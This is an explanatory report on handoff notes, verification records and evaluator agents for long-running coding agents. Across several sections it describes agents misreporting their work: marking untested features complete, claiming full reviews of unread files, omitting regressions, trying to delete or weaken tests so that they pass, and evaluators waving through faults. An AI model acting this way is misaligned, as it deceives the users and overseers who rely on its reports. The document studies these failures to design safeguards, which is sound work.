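- Progress is a checklist with timestamps. If the agent stops in the middle of a task, it splits the entry into what it has done and what remains.
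- Surprises & Discoveries is for unexpected behavior, with a short piece of evidence such as test output.
- The Decision Log gives each decision with its rationale, date and author.
- Outcomes & Retrospective compares the results with the original purpose.

The two companies agree that an agent should work in small steps, commit often and test behavior that a user can observe. They differ on how much to write down and where.

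| | November 2025 harness | Codex plan file |
|---|---|---|
| Main records | Feature list, progress log, start-up script and Git history | One plan, alongside the code and its Git history |
| Format | JSON for requirements, free text for the log | Markdown, mostly prose, with checklists only for progress |
| Unit of work | One feature per session | A milestone that someone can verify independently |
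| Reasons for decisions | No fixed place | A required log |
| Intended reader | A new session of the agent | Any agent or person without prior knowledge |

The decision log is probably the most useful difference for a successor, because it preserves the kind of reason that was lost on the flight from Dallas to Miami. OpenAI also asks for evidence next to each discovery, so that the reader can check it.

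The drawback is a longer document that the agent has to keep consistent. OpenAI requires every revision to be reflected in all sections, so one design change may require edits to the purpose, steps, tests and progress list. If the agent misses one, the plan contradicts itself. The agent can also rewrite the passages that define success, which Anthropic's engineers tried to prevent. OpenAI's safeguard is a note at the bottom of the plan describing each revision and the reason for it, but the agent writes that note too.

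OpenAI says a very similar document let Codex work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a longer run, in which an employee had GPT-5.3-Codex build a design tool from an empty project. The agent ran for about 25 hours without interruption, used about 13 million tokens and produced about 30,000 lines of code. It was guided by four Markdown files: a specification, a plan with milestones, operating instructions, and a record of status and decisions. The employee called these files the most important technique and credited them with keeping the agent on course.

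He may be right, but he called the run an experiment and reported no second run without the files. The agent also had a new model, a detailed specification, and tests after every milestone, any of which could have kept it on course. Because nothing interrupted the run, it mostly tested the files as a reference for an agent already at work, and it provides less evidence about whether a new session could have used them to take over.

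### Why resets came and went

The November harness started each coding session with an empty context, partly because of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved near its context limit. The model could track how much of its context window remained, which helped it plan, but Anthropic warned that it might begin to wrap up its work as the limit approached. Engineers nicknamed this behavior "context anxiety". An agent that does this stops because it expects to run out of room, whereas one that declares a half-built project done has misjudged what the project still needs. In both cases, the next agent may inherit unfinished work that looks complete.

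Anthropic first suggested that developers tell the model that the harness would compact its context automatically, so it should never stop early to save tokens, and that it should save its progress before the context refreshed. It also suggested starting a fresh context instead of compacting the old one in some cases, because Sonnet 4.5 was very good at working out the state of a project from its files.

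Anthropic had found resets essential with Sonnet 4.5 but dropped them once Opus 4.5 had largely stopped wrapping up work early. With Opus 4.6, it also no longer divided the work into sprints of one feature each, a restriction it had called critical in November 2025.

Prabaker and Wilson date the change differently. In their talk, Prabaker attributed early wrapping-up to Opus 4.5 and said it disappeared with Opus 4.6. Neither account comes with measurements, so we can't tell whether one is mistaken or whether the behavior faded gradually and lasted longer in some experiments than in others. Either way, developers can't safely decide whether to use resets from a model's name. Wilson advised them to decide based on the use case and their own evaluations.

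The engineers first cut the harness back radically, but the results got worse and they could not tell which components had mattered. They then removed one component at a time and looked at the effect, which was the closest they came to a controlled test. They kept the planner because without it the agent started building before it had specified the work and produced an application with fewer features. They also kept a separate evaluating agent, with fewer rounds of checking.

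The newer harness also kept the shared files, which the agents wrote to communicate with each other. Without scheduled resets, the agents had one fewer occasion to read the notes. Prabaker and Wilson still consider explicit criteria and structured files important in a continuous session, because compaction loses information.

### Memory that the agent keeps for itself

Some notes are kept across tasks. Claude Code starts every session by reading a file called CLAUDE.md, which contains the user's instructions, such as coding standards and the project's structure. Anthropic used to encourage users to add notes to this file by hand, using a keyboard shortcut. In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* listed this advice as out of date. Claude now saves memories on its own when they seem relevant to the work or the user.

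Claude Code uses both kinds of memory. Automatic memory holds what Claude has learned while working, such as build commands, debugging lessons and the user's preferences. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it into a session, so a memory further down may have no effect unless the agent looks for it. Anthropic warns that Claude treats both kinds as context, not as settings that the software enforces. A user who wants to block an action regardless of what the model decides has to install a hook, a check that runs before the agent uses a tool.

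Automatic memory may not replace a progress file or a feature list. A fact like "this project uses version 3 of the library" is useful in every session, but a note like "the export button is half finished" applies to one job and will soon be out of date. Anthropic's July advice mostly concerns lasting knowledge. For specifications, Anthropic now suggests richer references than simple Markdown files, such as a web page mock-up or a detailed test suite. A test suite can partly replace a feature list, and the successor can also run it.

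Anthropic also disclosed that Claude Code's system prompt used to forbid planning, decision or analysis documents unless the user asked for them. The agent was supposed to work from the conversation instead. The November harness took nearly the opposite approach and depended on such files. Both instructions could make sense, since a user who stays at the keyboard for a small change has little use for a decision log. But a developer who built a long-running agent on Claude Code's defaults would have had to ask for notes.

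For models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, the company removed over 80% of that system prompt and found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This comparison, though internal, supports the view that newer models need fewer instructions to write code. However, an evaluation that scores only the code would not detect a decline in the notes left for a later session.

Anthropic's hosted service for agents goes further by separating the upkeep of memory from the sessions that produce it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a process called "dreaming", released in May 2026 as a research preview. Dreaming runs on a schedule and reviews past sessions and stored memories for patterns that a single agent would not see, such as recurring mistakes, methods that several agents have converged on and shared team preferences. It then reorganizes the memories. Developers can let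 it make the changes automatically or review them first.

A process that reads the record of a session may describe it more accurately than an agent whose context is nearly full, and it can compare what several agents did. But agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake, which a curated memory could then present as established practice. A statement condensed from many sessions is also harder to trace to its evidence. Both problems are reasons to review changes to the memory, at least at first.

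The only result Anthropic reports for dreaming comes from a customer, the legal AI company Harvey, whose completion rates rose about sixfold in its own tests. Without the starting rate, we can't tell whether that was a rise from, say, 1% to 6% or from 15% to 90%.

### What the builders' evidence can support

The reports are most convincing about what goes wrong, because a company has little reason to invent failures of its own product and its engineers have read far more records of long runs than outsiders have. General praise deserves less trust. In its prompting guide, Anthropic described Sonnet 4.5 as giving fact-based progress reports instead of self-celebratory updates, but a model can sound more sober and still be wrong about whether a feature works. The following month, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude marked features as complete without adequate testing, and they later found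 that agents confidently praised mediocre work.

Evidence for the remedies is weaker. The November harness introduced a feature list, a progress log, a start-up script, a one-feature limit and browser testing together, so the report doesn't show how much each contributed. The comparison is also uneven because the failures Anthropic described came from a one-line request, while the harness apparently began with a detailed specification, which might have helped an agent without the harness too.

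Anthropic published one side-by-side comparison, for its later harness. An engineer gave Opus 4.5 the same prompt for a retro video game maker twice, once as a single agent and once with a planner, builder and evaluator. In the single agent's version, the characters appeared on screen but did not respond to input. The other version had a playable game, though with rough physics and a wall the player could not get past. The second run cost over 20 times as much, and Prabaker put it at about six hours and $200.

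The difference in quality is striking, but each setup was run only once, and the person who judged the results had built the harness. The single agent might also have found the fault with 20 times the budget. The comparison is even weaker evidence about the effect of handoff notes, since the harness ran without resets and added two extra agents. Measuring that effect requires experiments that vary only the notes.

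It is also unclear how far the results apply to other work. Anthropic tuned the November harness for web applications. It thought the lessons would probably apply to fields such as scientific research and financial modeling, but had not shown this. Web applications suit the method unusually well because a browser can test most features within seconds. Wilson said that the full pattern is mainly for new projects and needs substantial testing and customization on existing ones. An existing codebase has conventions and obligations that no initializer wrote down. Prabaker and Wilson also said that their quality scores were not very comparable across products or runs, which limits the conclusions that can be drawn even from the company's internal results.

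OpenAI and Anthropic arrived at similar files, which modestly supports the general idea. This would be stronger evidence if they had worked in isolation, but developers read and copy each other's methods. For example, OpenAI's 25-hour run drew on published work by Cursor, another maker of programming tools.

Anthropic's engineers argue that every component of a harness is based on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions may be wrong from the start or become outdated as models improve. They recommend re-examining the harness whenever a new model appears. Resets and the one-feature limit compensated for weaknesses of particular models, so they are good candidates to remove. There is more reason to keep the list of requirements, because even a better model can't know what a user asked for in an earlier session unless there is a record of it.

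## How notes can separate verified from unverified claims

A passing mark in a feature list does not show whether the agent tested the feature in a browser or only believed it was finished. The next agent therefore has to either repeat every check or trust every mark.

Not all of an agent's claims about its own work can be trusted. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted agents' inaccurate claims about their work by type and found that 235 of them (69.3%) overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to a new branch (a separate line of versions) instead of the branch used by the pull request (a proposal to merge changes into the project) it was supposed to update. The tests did pass, but they didn't check where the work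 had been uploaded.

### What a verified entry contains

A verified entry has five parts, and each one guards against a particular mistake.

| Part | What it records | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One behavior, narrow enough for the check to settle | A reader takes "login works" to include password resets that nobody tried |
| Check | The exact command, or the steps someone took in the browser | The successor cannot repeat it |
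| Result | The outcome, including failures and skipped tests | "All tests pass" hides two disabled tests |
| Version | The commit, and any changes not yet committed | The check ran on different code |
| Time | When the check ran | Nobody notices that something outside the code has changed since |

The version that a test result came from can matter even within a single session. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which coding agents built other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of what they had done. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The claim may have been true of an earlier version. A version identifier next to the result would have made the mismatch easy to find.

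A commit identifies only the code, so the entry also needs a time. A login that worked on Monday can fail on Thursday even if the code hasn't changed, because a security certificate has expired or another company has changed a service the login depends on.

It helps to sort the unverified statements too, because they call for different responses from the successor:

- An inference is a conclusion from something the writer observed. The note should give the observation, so that the successor can judge the reasoning.
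- An intention is something the writer planned to do, or meant the code to do.
- An open doubt is something the writer noticed and could not explain.

Intentions are easy to mistake for results. "Added account lockout" may describe code that the agent wrote but never ran.

Suppose an agent ends its session with the note "login works, all tests pass". With invented details, a properly separated record might look like this:

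```text
VERIFIED
Claim:       A registered user can log in with the right password
Check:       npm test -- login
Result:      14 passed, 0 failed, 2 skipped
Version:     commit 4e1c9a7, no uncommitted changes
Time:        5 October, 14:20 UTC

Claim:       After login, the browser shows the user's account page
Check:       Logged in as test user "maria" in Chrome (login-07.png)
Result:      Account page appeared with the right name
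Version:     commit 4e1c9a7, no uncommitted changes
Time:        5 October, 14:26 UTC

NOT VERIFIED
Inference:   Login should also work in Safari, because the page uses
             only standard code. Nobody has tried it.
Intention:   Lock an account after five wrong passwords.
             Code written, never run.
Open doubt:  The 2 skipped tests cover expired passwords. They failed
             at 13:50 and this session disabled them. Cause unknown.
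```

A successor who read only the original five words would not have learned about the disabled tests and might have assumed that "login works" included the lockout.

*Report Verification Honestly*, a practitioner's guide, recommends listing important checks that did not run and the remaining risk, and avoiding phrases such as "should work". The Safari line meets that standard only because it includes a reason and an acknowledgment that nobody has tried it.

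A successor with little time should use it to check claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, and a report counted as unsupported only if something in the records contradicted it, so an untested but confident guess could still count as supported.

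### Rules that the harness can enforce

An agent told to write accurate notes still relies on the same judgment that produced its overconfident claims, so developers have moved some of the rules into files and software.

The simplest rule is that every item starts out marked as failing, as in Anthropic's feature list. If an agent forgets to update an entry, the next session wastes some time on a feature that already works. If items started out marked as passing, the same mistake would hide a missing feature.

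Another rule, which Anthropic's harness gave the agent as an instruction, is that only the status field may change. But strict instructions about tests might backfire. In *that time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026), a programmer describes asking five sessions of an agent why they were trying to get rid of tests. Four gave almost the same answer: their instructions made them responsible for all tests and treated a single failure as close to failure of the project, and deleted tests can't fail. The programmer had lost the logs and was paraphrasing, and a model's explanation of its behavior may not be the real cause. The programmer had also found models notoriously bad at following rules that begin with "don't" or "never", which is a reason to have software reject forbidden edits.

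Locking the list does not protect the tests. An agent could leave the entry "user can log in" untouched and weaken the corresponding test until it passes. The programmer thought that blocking all edits to test files would do more harm than good, presumably because an agent often has to write or correct tests. A workable compromise would be to let the agent edit them but treat any mark that relies on an edited test as unverified until someone has looked at the change.

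A stronger rule allows a status to change only when there is recorded evidence. Anthropic released example code for this, and *Agent trajectory viewer* reproduces its documentation. One script tracks whether the agent has opened a piece of evidence, such as a screenshot or a console log. Another runs before the agent writes to the results file and blocks changes, such as marking a feature as passing, if the agent hasn't opened any evidence.

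The screenshot the agent opened may be unrelated to the test, however. In the published version, opening any screenshot unlocks one change, so an agent could open a picture of the login page and mark the export button as passing. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests extending the script to record which test each screenshot belongs to. Even then, the script would only establish that the agent opened the picture, which might show an error message. The scripts also need Python. Without it they silently do nothing, and a user who didn't know this would see marks that appeared to have gone through the gate. Anthropic presents the code as example components and does not maintain it.

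Software can also run the check. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation describes a script that runs when the agent tries to end its turn and keeps the turn from ending until the check passes. After eight blocks in a row, Claude Code lets the turn end anyway to prevent an endless loop. A turn can therefore end without the check having passed, so the harness still needs to record the result.

The same documentation advises users to have Claude show evidence instead of asserting success, such as the command it ran and its output. This helps most when the evidence comes straight from the log, because an agent can misreport its own results. In *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although it had recorded scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four regressions that it had recorded for the version it delivered.

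In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) tested successor agents with structured notes filled in partly by software and partly by the predecessor agent. Software records the changed source files, any other files left behind, the latest change and the latest validation command. The predecessor fills in the remaining fields, including uncertainty and the risk of undoing a change, from evidence it could observe at the time. Software cannot recover a doubt from a log if the agent never expressed it. KC and Budathoki also instruct successors to treat the note as historical evidence and to inspect the project before relying on the note.

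It also makes sense for software to list the files an agent opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks that required reading a set of files. The agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. A harness could produce the correct list from its log without relying on the model's judgment, although an agent may open a file without reading it carefully.

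### Why the worker should not grade itself

A recorded check is weak evidence if it was too easy to pass, and the agent that did the work usually chooses the check. Anthropic found that agents confidently praise their own mediocre work. The problem was worst in design, where no test can settle whether a page looks generic, but agents also showed poor judgment on tasks with verifiable outcomes.

Anthropic's engineers responded by giving the evaluation to a separate agent with its own instructions. In early runs, this evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed faults that appeared only in unusual cases. An engineer read its logs for places where its judgment differed from a person's and changed its instructions to correct them. After several rounds of this, the evaluator graded reasonably, but it still missed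 small layout problems and bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

The engineers nevertheless found it much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make a builder critical of its own work. Prabaker and Wilson compare the evaluator's job to judging a painting or a meal, which people can do without being able to make a better one. An evaluator that starts with an empty context also hasn't read the builder's reasons for thinking the code is right. In the game maker, the evaluator found a fault in how the server matched web addresses to functions. Prabaker said that unit tests had missed the fault and that it could have broken the product in real use.

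None of this evidence includes error rates, but *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) measured how well agents judge finished work by asking them to estimate the probability that a task had succeeded. With an ordinary prompt, the agents looked for signs of success and rarely tried to prove the work wrong. When instructed to look for bugs first, they were less overconfident. The average gap between their confidence and the actual success rate fell from 42 to 30 percentage points for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude.

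Much of that gain may come from the agents becoming less confident about everything. The study also measured how well they distinguished successful work from failures, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Claude improved from 0.55 to 0.64, but GPT stayed at about 0.55. An agent that lowers all its estimates brings them closer to its actual success rate, but it is hardly any better at deciding which features to mark as passing. It needs to run the software to decide that, which is what Anthropic's evaluator did.

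Anthropic warns that a reviewer prompted to find gaps will usually report some even if the work is sound. A builder that tries to fix them all will add unnecessary layers of code and tests for situations that cannot occur. Anthropic advises having the reviewer flag only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

It also makes sense to keep the evaluator from changing what it evaluates. In Anthropic's example code, the evaluator has no tools for writing or editing files. It reviews the changes and the screenshots, then returns either a pass or a list of findings that becomes the opening prompt of the next building session. If the builder took the screenshots, though, the evaluator sees only what the builder chose to show it, unless it opens the application itself.

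### Agreeing on "done" before the work starts

An agent that decides after the fact what counts as success can settle on a test that its code already passes. Anthropic's harness for Opus 4.5 therefore had the builder and evaluator agree on a contract before each stage of the work. Prabaker and Wilson describe the procedure:

1. The builder proposes a feature and the tests that would show that it works.
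2. The evaluator objects to excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases.
3. They exchange files until they agree.
4. The builder writes the code, and the evaluator grades it against the contract.

The contract for the game maker's level editor had 27 criteria. Each criterion gives the successor a claim and a way to check it, with only the result, version and time left to fill in. Precise criteria also made failures easier to fix, because the evaluator could name the specific behavior that was wrong.

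Two agents can still agree on the wrong criteria. If the user wanted levels that players could share and neither agent understood this, the editor could meet all 27 criteria and still disappoint the user. Because the contract is a file, the user can read it before the work starts, when mistakes are easiest to correct.

### When a claim expires

A claim is verified only for the version that was checked. After later changes, the claim may still be true, but the recorded check no longer establishes that.

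A scheme for checking this by machine comes from Pandey, in *Handover*, a practitioner's account of a tool that its author built. A handoff document in this scheme starts with a short header that software can read. Its main fields are:

- `true_at_sha`, the identifier of the commit at which the contents were true
- `verify_cmd`, a command that tests the work
- `first_action`, what the successor should do first
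- `status`, which the writer cannot set to "done" without a verification command.

A program then scores the document's structure from 0 to 100 using only the text, which is enough to detect missing fields. The text alone can't show whether the claims are true, so the program also checks them against the project. It measures how much the code has changed since the recorded commit, runs the verification command, and runs each claim's individual check to find which claims have gone stale. No language model is involved, so an agent can't persuade the program to overlook a failed check.

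Pandey built the tool after watching an agent audit a branch that was 288 commits behind the main version of the project. Other changes had already fixed nearly every fault the agent reported. Pandey believes the agent was working properly but had trusted a handoff note that nobody had verified. Pandey uses this account of a single incident to introduce the tool as a solution, and doesn't include the note or the log. The agent could also have discovered the problem with a single Git command if its startup steps had included comparing the branch with the main version.

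The agent's findings may all have been correct for the branch it audited. If that branch had not changed since the predecessor wrote the note, comparing the note with the branch would have found nothing stale. A check for expired claims therefore has to compare the note with the version the user cares about.

Counting commits is also a rough measure, because one change to a shared library might break the login while forty changes to the documentation will not. *Cuff*, another command-line tool, links each completion claim to the state of the project in which its check passed, and rejects the evidence if the current state doesn't match. This is safe but would force an agent to recheck a great deal after trivial changes. A harness could instead let a claim expire only when certain files change, but somebody has to decide which files the login depends on, and may overlook one. A reasonable compromise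 is to rerun fast tests after every change and slow ones when related files change or the last result reaches a certain age.

Pandey also tried to measure whether such a document helps. The test projects contained traps, such as a change that an earlier session had made and then reversed. In the first run, every agent avoided every trap, even the one with no document, because Pandey had left the answers in code comments. In the corrected run, the agents' results differed on one of the three traps. The agent with a misleading summary and the agent with no document both reintroduced a pricing bug, and the agent with the structured document did not. Each condition ran once, and Pandey calls the result a pilot, so it shows only that the test can work.

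### How false marks accumulate

As a hypothetical example, suppose agents have attempted 150 features, of which 120 work and 30 are broken. Their check passes every working feature but also passes 30% of the broken ones, which is 9. The list then contains 129 features marked as passing, and 9 of them, or 7%, are broken.

That figure depends on how much of the work is correct, as well as on the check. If only 75 of the 150 features worked, the same check would pass about 22 of the 75 broken ones, and about 23% of the passing marks would be false. A check that worked well on an easy project can therefore produce an unreliable list on a harder one.

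Now suppose the agents continue for ten more sessions and each session breaks 1% of the features that still work. Of the original 120, 120 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 108.5 still work, so between 11 and 12 have broken. If nobody has rechecked the marks, about 20 of the 129 (16%) are now false. More than half of these were true when the agent wrote them, so even a perfect check at that time would not have prevented them.

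The agents could improve the check so that it passes only 10% of broken features, or rerun it after the tenth session on every feature marked as passing. The table is based on the assumption that a broken feature that passes the check once will pass it again.

| | Nobody rechecks | Agents recheck after ten sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Check passes 30% of broken features | about 20 of 129 false (16%) | about 12 of 121 false (10%) |
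| Check passes 10% of broken features | about 14 of 123 false (12%) | about 4 of 113 false (4%) |

Either change alone leaves at least one mark in ten false. Rerunning a weak check finds most of the features that have broken since they were marked, but none of the original 9 mistakes. A better check can't detect later damage if nobody repeats it. Each mark therefore needs a good check and a date. The date, or preferably the commit, also shows which features to recheck first. Under these assumptions, a feature that worked ten sessions ago has nearly a 10% chance of having broken since, compared with 1% for one that worked a session ago.

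In real projects, breakages tend to cluster in the parts that agents are changing, and one bad commit can break thirty features at once. This is a reason to recheck the affected area soon after a large change rather than treat all old verification marks alike.

### What the separation costs

Notes of this kind are longer, but sometimes only modestly. In KC and Budathoki's experiments, the median opening prompt was about 7,200 characters without notes, 10,000 with structured notes, and 87,000 with the full log. But each of those notes covered a single programming task. For a project with 200 features, 60 words of evidence per feature would add up to 12,000 words, or around 16,000 tokens, each time an agent read the whole list. It makes more sense to keep a short status list and put the evidence in separate files that the successor opens when it needs them.

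Checking takes more time than writing. If a browser test takes 30 seconds, rechecking all 129 marks takes more than an hour, several times the length of a typical coding session in Anthropic's demonstration package. In the study of overconfidence, agents that reviewed skeptically by searching for bugs averaged 23.4 steps and $0.52 per task, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for ordinary review. Anthropic found that a separate evaluator was worth using when the task was at the edge of what the model could do alone, but unnecessary on easier work.

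Labels can also give a reader false confidence. A document can score 100 for structure in Pandey's scheme and still omit something important, and Pandey asks users to report such cases. An agent can fill in all five parts of a verified entry even if its check hardly tested anything. A successor that sees the word "verified" may then be less likely to recheck the claim than if it had read a vague sentence, although only experiments can show how much such labels influence a model.

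One easy precaution is to claim no more than the check tested. In Anthropic's music program, "verified: audio recording" would have been false, but "verified: the recording button switches on and off" would have been true. The narrower wording would also have left the next agent with an obvious question about the microphone.

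## What the notes tell the returning user

A user who returns after several hours usually has to decide whether to accept the work, correct it or let the agent continue. They rarely have time to rerun the tests or read every change, so they depend on the agent's notes to them or on a log it wrote for its successor.

Finding the right session is easier than recovering the context of the work. *Omo* (2026), which presents an interface for returning to agents, comes from a two-person team that found it easier to start agents than to keep track of which one needed an answer, where each project stood and what was already finished. Dashboards show which agents are running and summarize their state, but *Omo* identifies recovering the context as a problem that current tools don't solve. *Calm Agent* (2026), a position paper, proposes that a user should be able to understand the state of a task without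 reviewing its full history.

### Five questions and where to find the answers

| What the user needs to know | Record that answers it | Problem with relying on the successor's log |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Commit history, with a sentence on the visible effect | It names files and functions, not what the product now does |
| What did the agent check? | Verified entries, with the test output | "Fixed" may mean tested or only written |
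| What did the agent decide on my behalf? | Decision log | Choices appear as facts about the code |
| What is uncertain? | List of unverified claims | Doubts turn into tasks, such as "look at test 2" |
| What is waiting for my approval? | A separate list of requests | "Next: delete the old table" reads as an instruction to the successor |

The last row is the most neglected. Neither the files in Anthropic's November harness nor the four running sections of OpenAI's plan include a list of requests to the user. If an agent writes a pending request under "next steps", its successor may carry it out.

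A log is also in the wrong order for this reader. It runs from the first event to the last, so a choice that the user would have rejected may sit in the middle of forty entries about bugs. A page for the user can start with the state of the work and leave the history to the log. For the login example in the previous section, it might look like this:

```text
STATUS, 17:30      Login works in Chrome. Not ready to release.
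Changed            Registered users can log in and see their account page.
Checked            14 login tests passed. The agent disabled 2 that had
                   failed (expired passwords). Output: login-tests.txt
Decided for you    Accounts lock after 5 wrong passwords. You gave no
                   number. The code exists but has never run.
Uncertain          Nobody has tried Safari.
Needs your answer  Delete the old user table? The agent will leave it
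                   alone until you reply.
```

The drawback is that the agent must now keep two accounts consistent. Building the page from the same entries that the successor reads would reduce the risk of contradictions, and links to the evidence would let the user check a surprising line.

### An engineer who reads the handoffs

An engineer writing on slhck.info works similarly. They relied on Claude Code's compaction at first but found it too opaque. When they returned to a session, they could not easily see what the summary had kept or discarded, or which assumptions had survived. Claude listed the files it had reread and little else.

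The engineer now has the agent write an explicit handoff that restates the original goal and covers the work done, the important files, the current state and the next steps. The handoff also lists "undocumented gotchas", which the engineer considers the most important part. These are constraints, dead ends and questionable assumptions that the agent found while investigating but that never became part of the code.

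The handoffs are in a folder in the project's repository, and the engineer commits each version, so anyone can see when a statement changed. Before the next session starts, the engineer can question an assumption or change direction. For an engineer returning after two or three days, a short summary on the Trello task board links to the full handoff.

This is one engineer's preference, without a comparison of results. Correcting a handoff also requires knowing the project well enough to notice a mistake. The engineer used to know nearly everything about their own work, but admits this is no longer true now that several agents work on several tasks at once.

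### Slack's journal and critic

Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes a larger system that investigates security alerts. An agent called the Director decides what to ask, Experts search the data, and a Critic reviews their findings. The agents pass no message history from one run to the next and rely entirely on the Director's journal and two documents from the Critic, a review and a timeline.

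The Director labels each journal entry as a decision, observation, finding, question, action or hypothesis, and can cite evidence. The software adds the time and the phase of the investigation. With these labels, a returning user can look up the decisions or the open questions separately. A "finding" is supposed to be a confirmed fact, but the Director decides what counts as one, and the journaling tool only stores the entries.

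The Critic checks the Experts' findings and scores each one from 0 to 1. It can open the searches that an Expert cites and see what data came back. Staff can use the scores to decide which conclusions need scrutiny. Of 170,000 findings, the Critic rated 37.7% trustworthy and put 25.8% below its threshold for plausibility. Slack doesn't report how often people agree with the scores, so the 25.8% is not a measured error rate. Slack acknowledges that the Critic is also a model and could give false assurance, so it uses a stronger model for this job and limits it to judging the findings submitted.

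Slack's published example shows why a person should read more than the journal. A developer had installed a package, which set off an alert about a kernel module. The journal records that all four Experts considered it a false positive. The Critic reached the same conclusion in its timeline but listed three gaps in the evidence. One was that a secondary analyst had used the wrong field name and searched the wrong path, so the agreement was weaker than it looked. The Director had also entered "false positive" in the journal as a preliminary assessment before writing its targeted query for an Expert. Every agent receives the journal, so the Experts may have known which answer to expect.

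Staff can inspect this record, but Slack doesn't describe a step for correcting it. The engineer with the handoff files can delete a wrong assumption before the next session reads it. An analyst at Slack who knows something the logs don't show would need a similar way to add it to the journal.

### What people do with the reports they get

Most users probably read less carefully than that engineer. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers rarely followed an agent's reasoning while it worked. Afterwards, many skimmed its summary of changes, assumed it had followed its plan, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They tended to trust the agent when they didn't know a programming library, even though they were least able to spot mistakes then.

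One developer judged that an agent had done the right thing "based on what it said". *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes the plan and report, which the agent writes, from the log, which records the actions it executed. Relying on the report is a weak check because a match with the plan shows only that the agent's two accounts agree, which they could do even if it had skipped a step.

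Another developer read and approved every line instead of skimming, because colleagues would rely on him to know how the code worked. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers, and most of the tasks were small, so we can learn little from the interviews about users returning after long runs. Users would presumably be more tempted to skim longer reports.

*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found a similar difference in 6,819 accepted pull requests by agents. Core developers engaged more deeply in reviews, while peripheral developers tended to merge the work even when verification was incomplete. The study covered only accepted work, so it can't show how often either group rejected a bad change.

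Better presentation can help the returning user. In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 30 participants do arithmetic while an agent filled in a spreadsheet with two deliberate errors in each column. The participants used three interfaces in turn: an ordinary chat, a chat with a small window showing a short text status, and Sidekick. Sidekick used colors and screenshots to show how the agent was doing, and gave a spoken summary with a replay of the agent's actions when the user returned.

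Spreadsheets averaged 2.51 errors with the chat, 2.32 with the text status and 1.31 with Sidekick. Participants did not spend significantly more time monitoring the agent with Sidekick, so the improvement probably came from the information they received. One participant said that the text display, which never changed color, "made it seem everything was fine". A progress file that is updated regularly but has no place for problems could give a user the same impression.

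The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the summary shown to returning users, because Sidekick changed several things at once. Sessions also lasted only eight minutes. Participants reported similar trust in all three interfaces even though their results differed, which is a reason to measure users' decisions as well as their opinions.

In *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026), people resumed an academic search using either AI-written summaries or their own notes. Those with the summaries felt better supported in resuming the task, though both groups felt about equally well prepared. The summaries may simply have been easier to read, and a fluent summary with a mistake might have received the same rating.

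None of these studies isolates the effect of a progress file on a returning user. *Omo* proposes an experiment on whether people resume agent work correctly, but it would compare ways of arranging sessions on a screen. A direct test would give users the same finished work with different notes and count how often they accepted work they should have rejected. It would also need to establish whether they had read the notes. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of ten developers, points out that scrolling or leaving a window open does not prove attention.

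### How often agents misinform the user

The habit of trusting summaries matters because many contain false or unsupported claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one such claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of cases where users had challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages (median three) and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.57), excluding the user's pauses to read and think.

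Some errors were small, such as a report that pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14 when they had risen to 10. Others could have led to a bad decision. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the previous version and the new one had not started. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the error rate may differ elsewhere.

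Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for visible disagreements and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had reported its work inaccurately. Episodes became less frequent over time, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew. The count can't include false reports that the user believed. The two studies share a source of sessions, so they are not fully independent.

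False claims of completeness are especially hard for a user to notice. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, some agents left at least one required file unread. They claimed to have reviewed everything in 52.8% of those runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and disclosed it in the remaining fifth. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that disclosed the gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

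A user who checks in halfway may also be told the wrong stage of the task. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026), customer service agents labeled each message with the stage their task had reached. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but at most 11.5% of the time in between. Among the models that were weakest mid-task, most wrong labels named a stage the agent had already passed. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 5, were much more accurate mid-task but often failed to label finished tasks as finished. The labels were meant for software, so the results may not carry over to written summaries.

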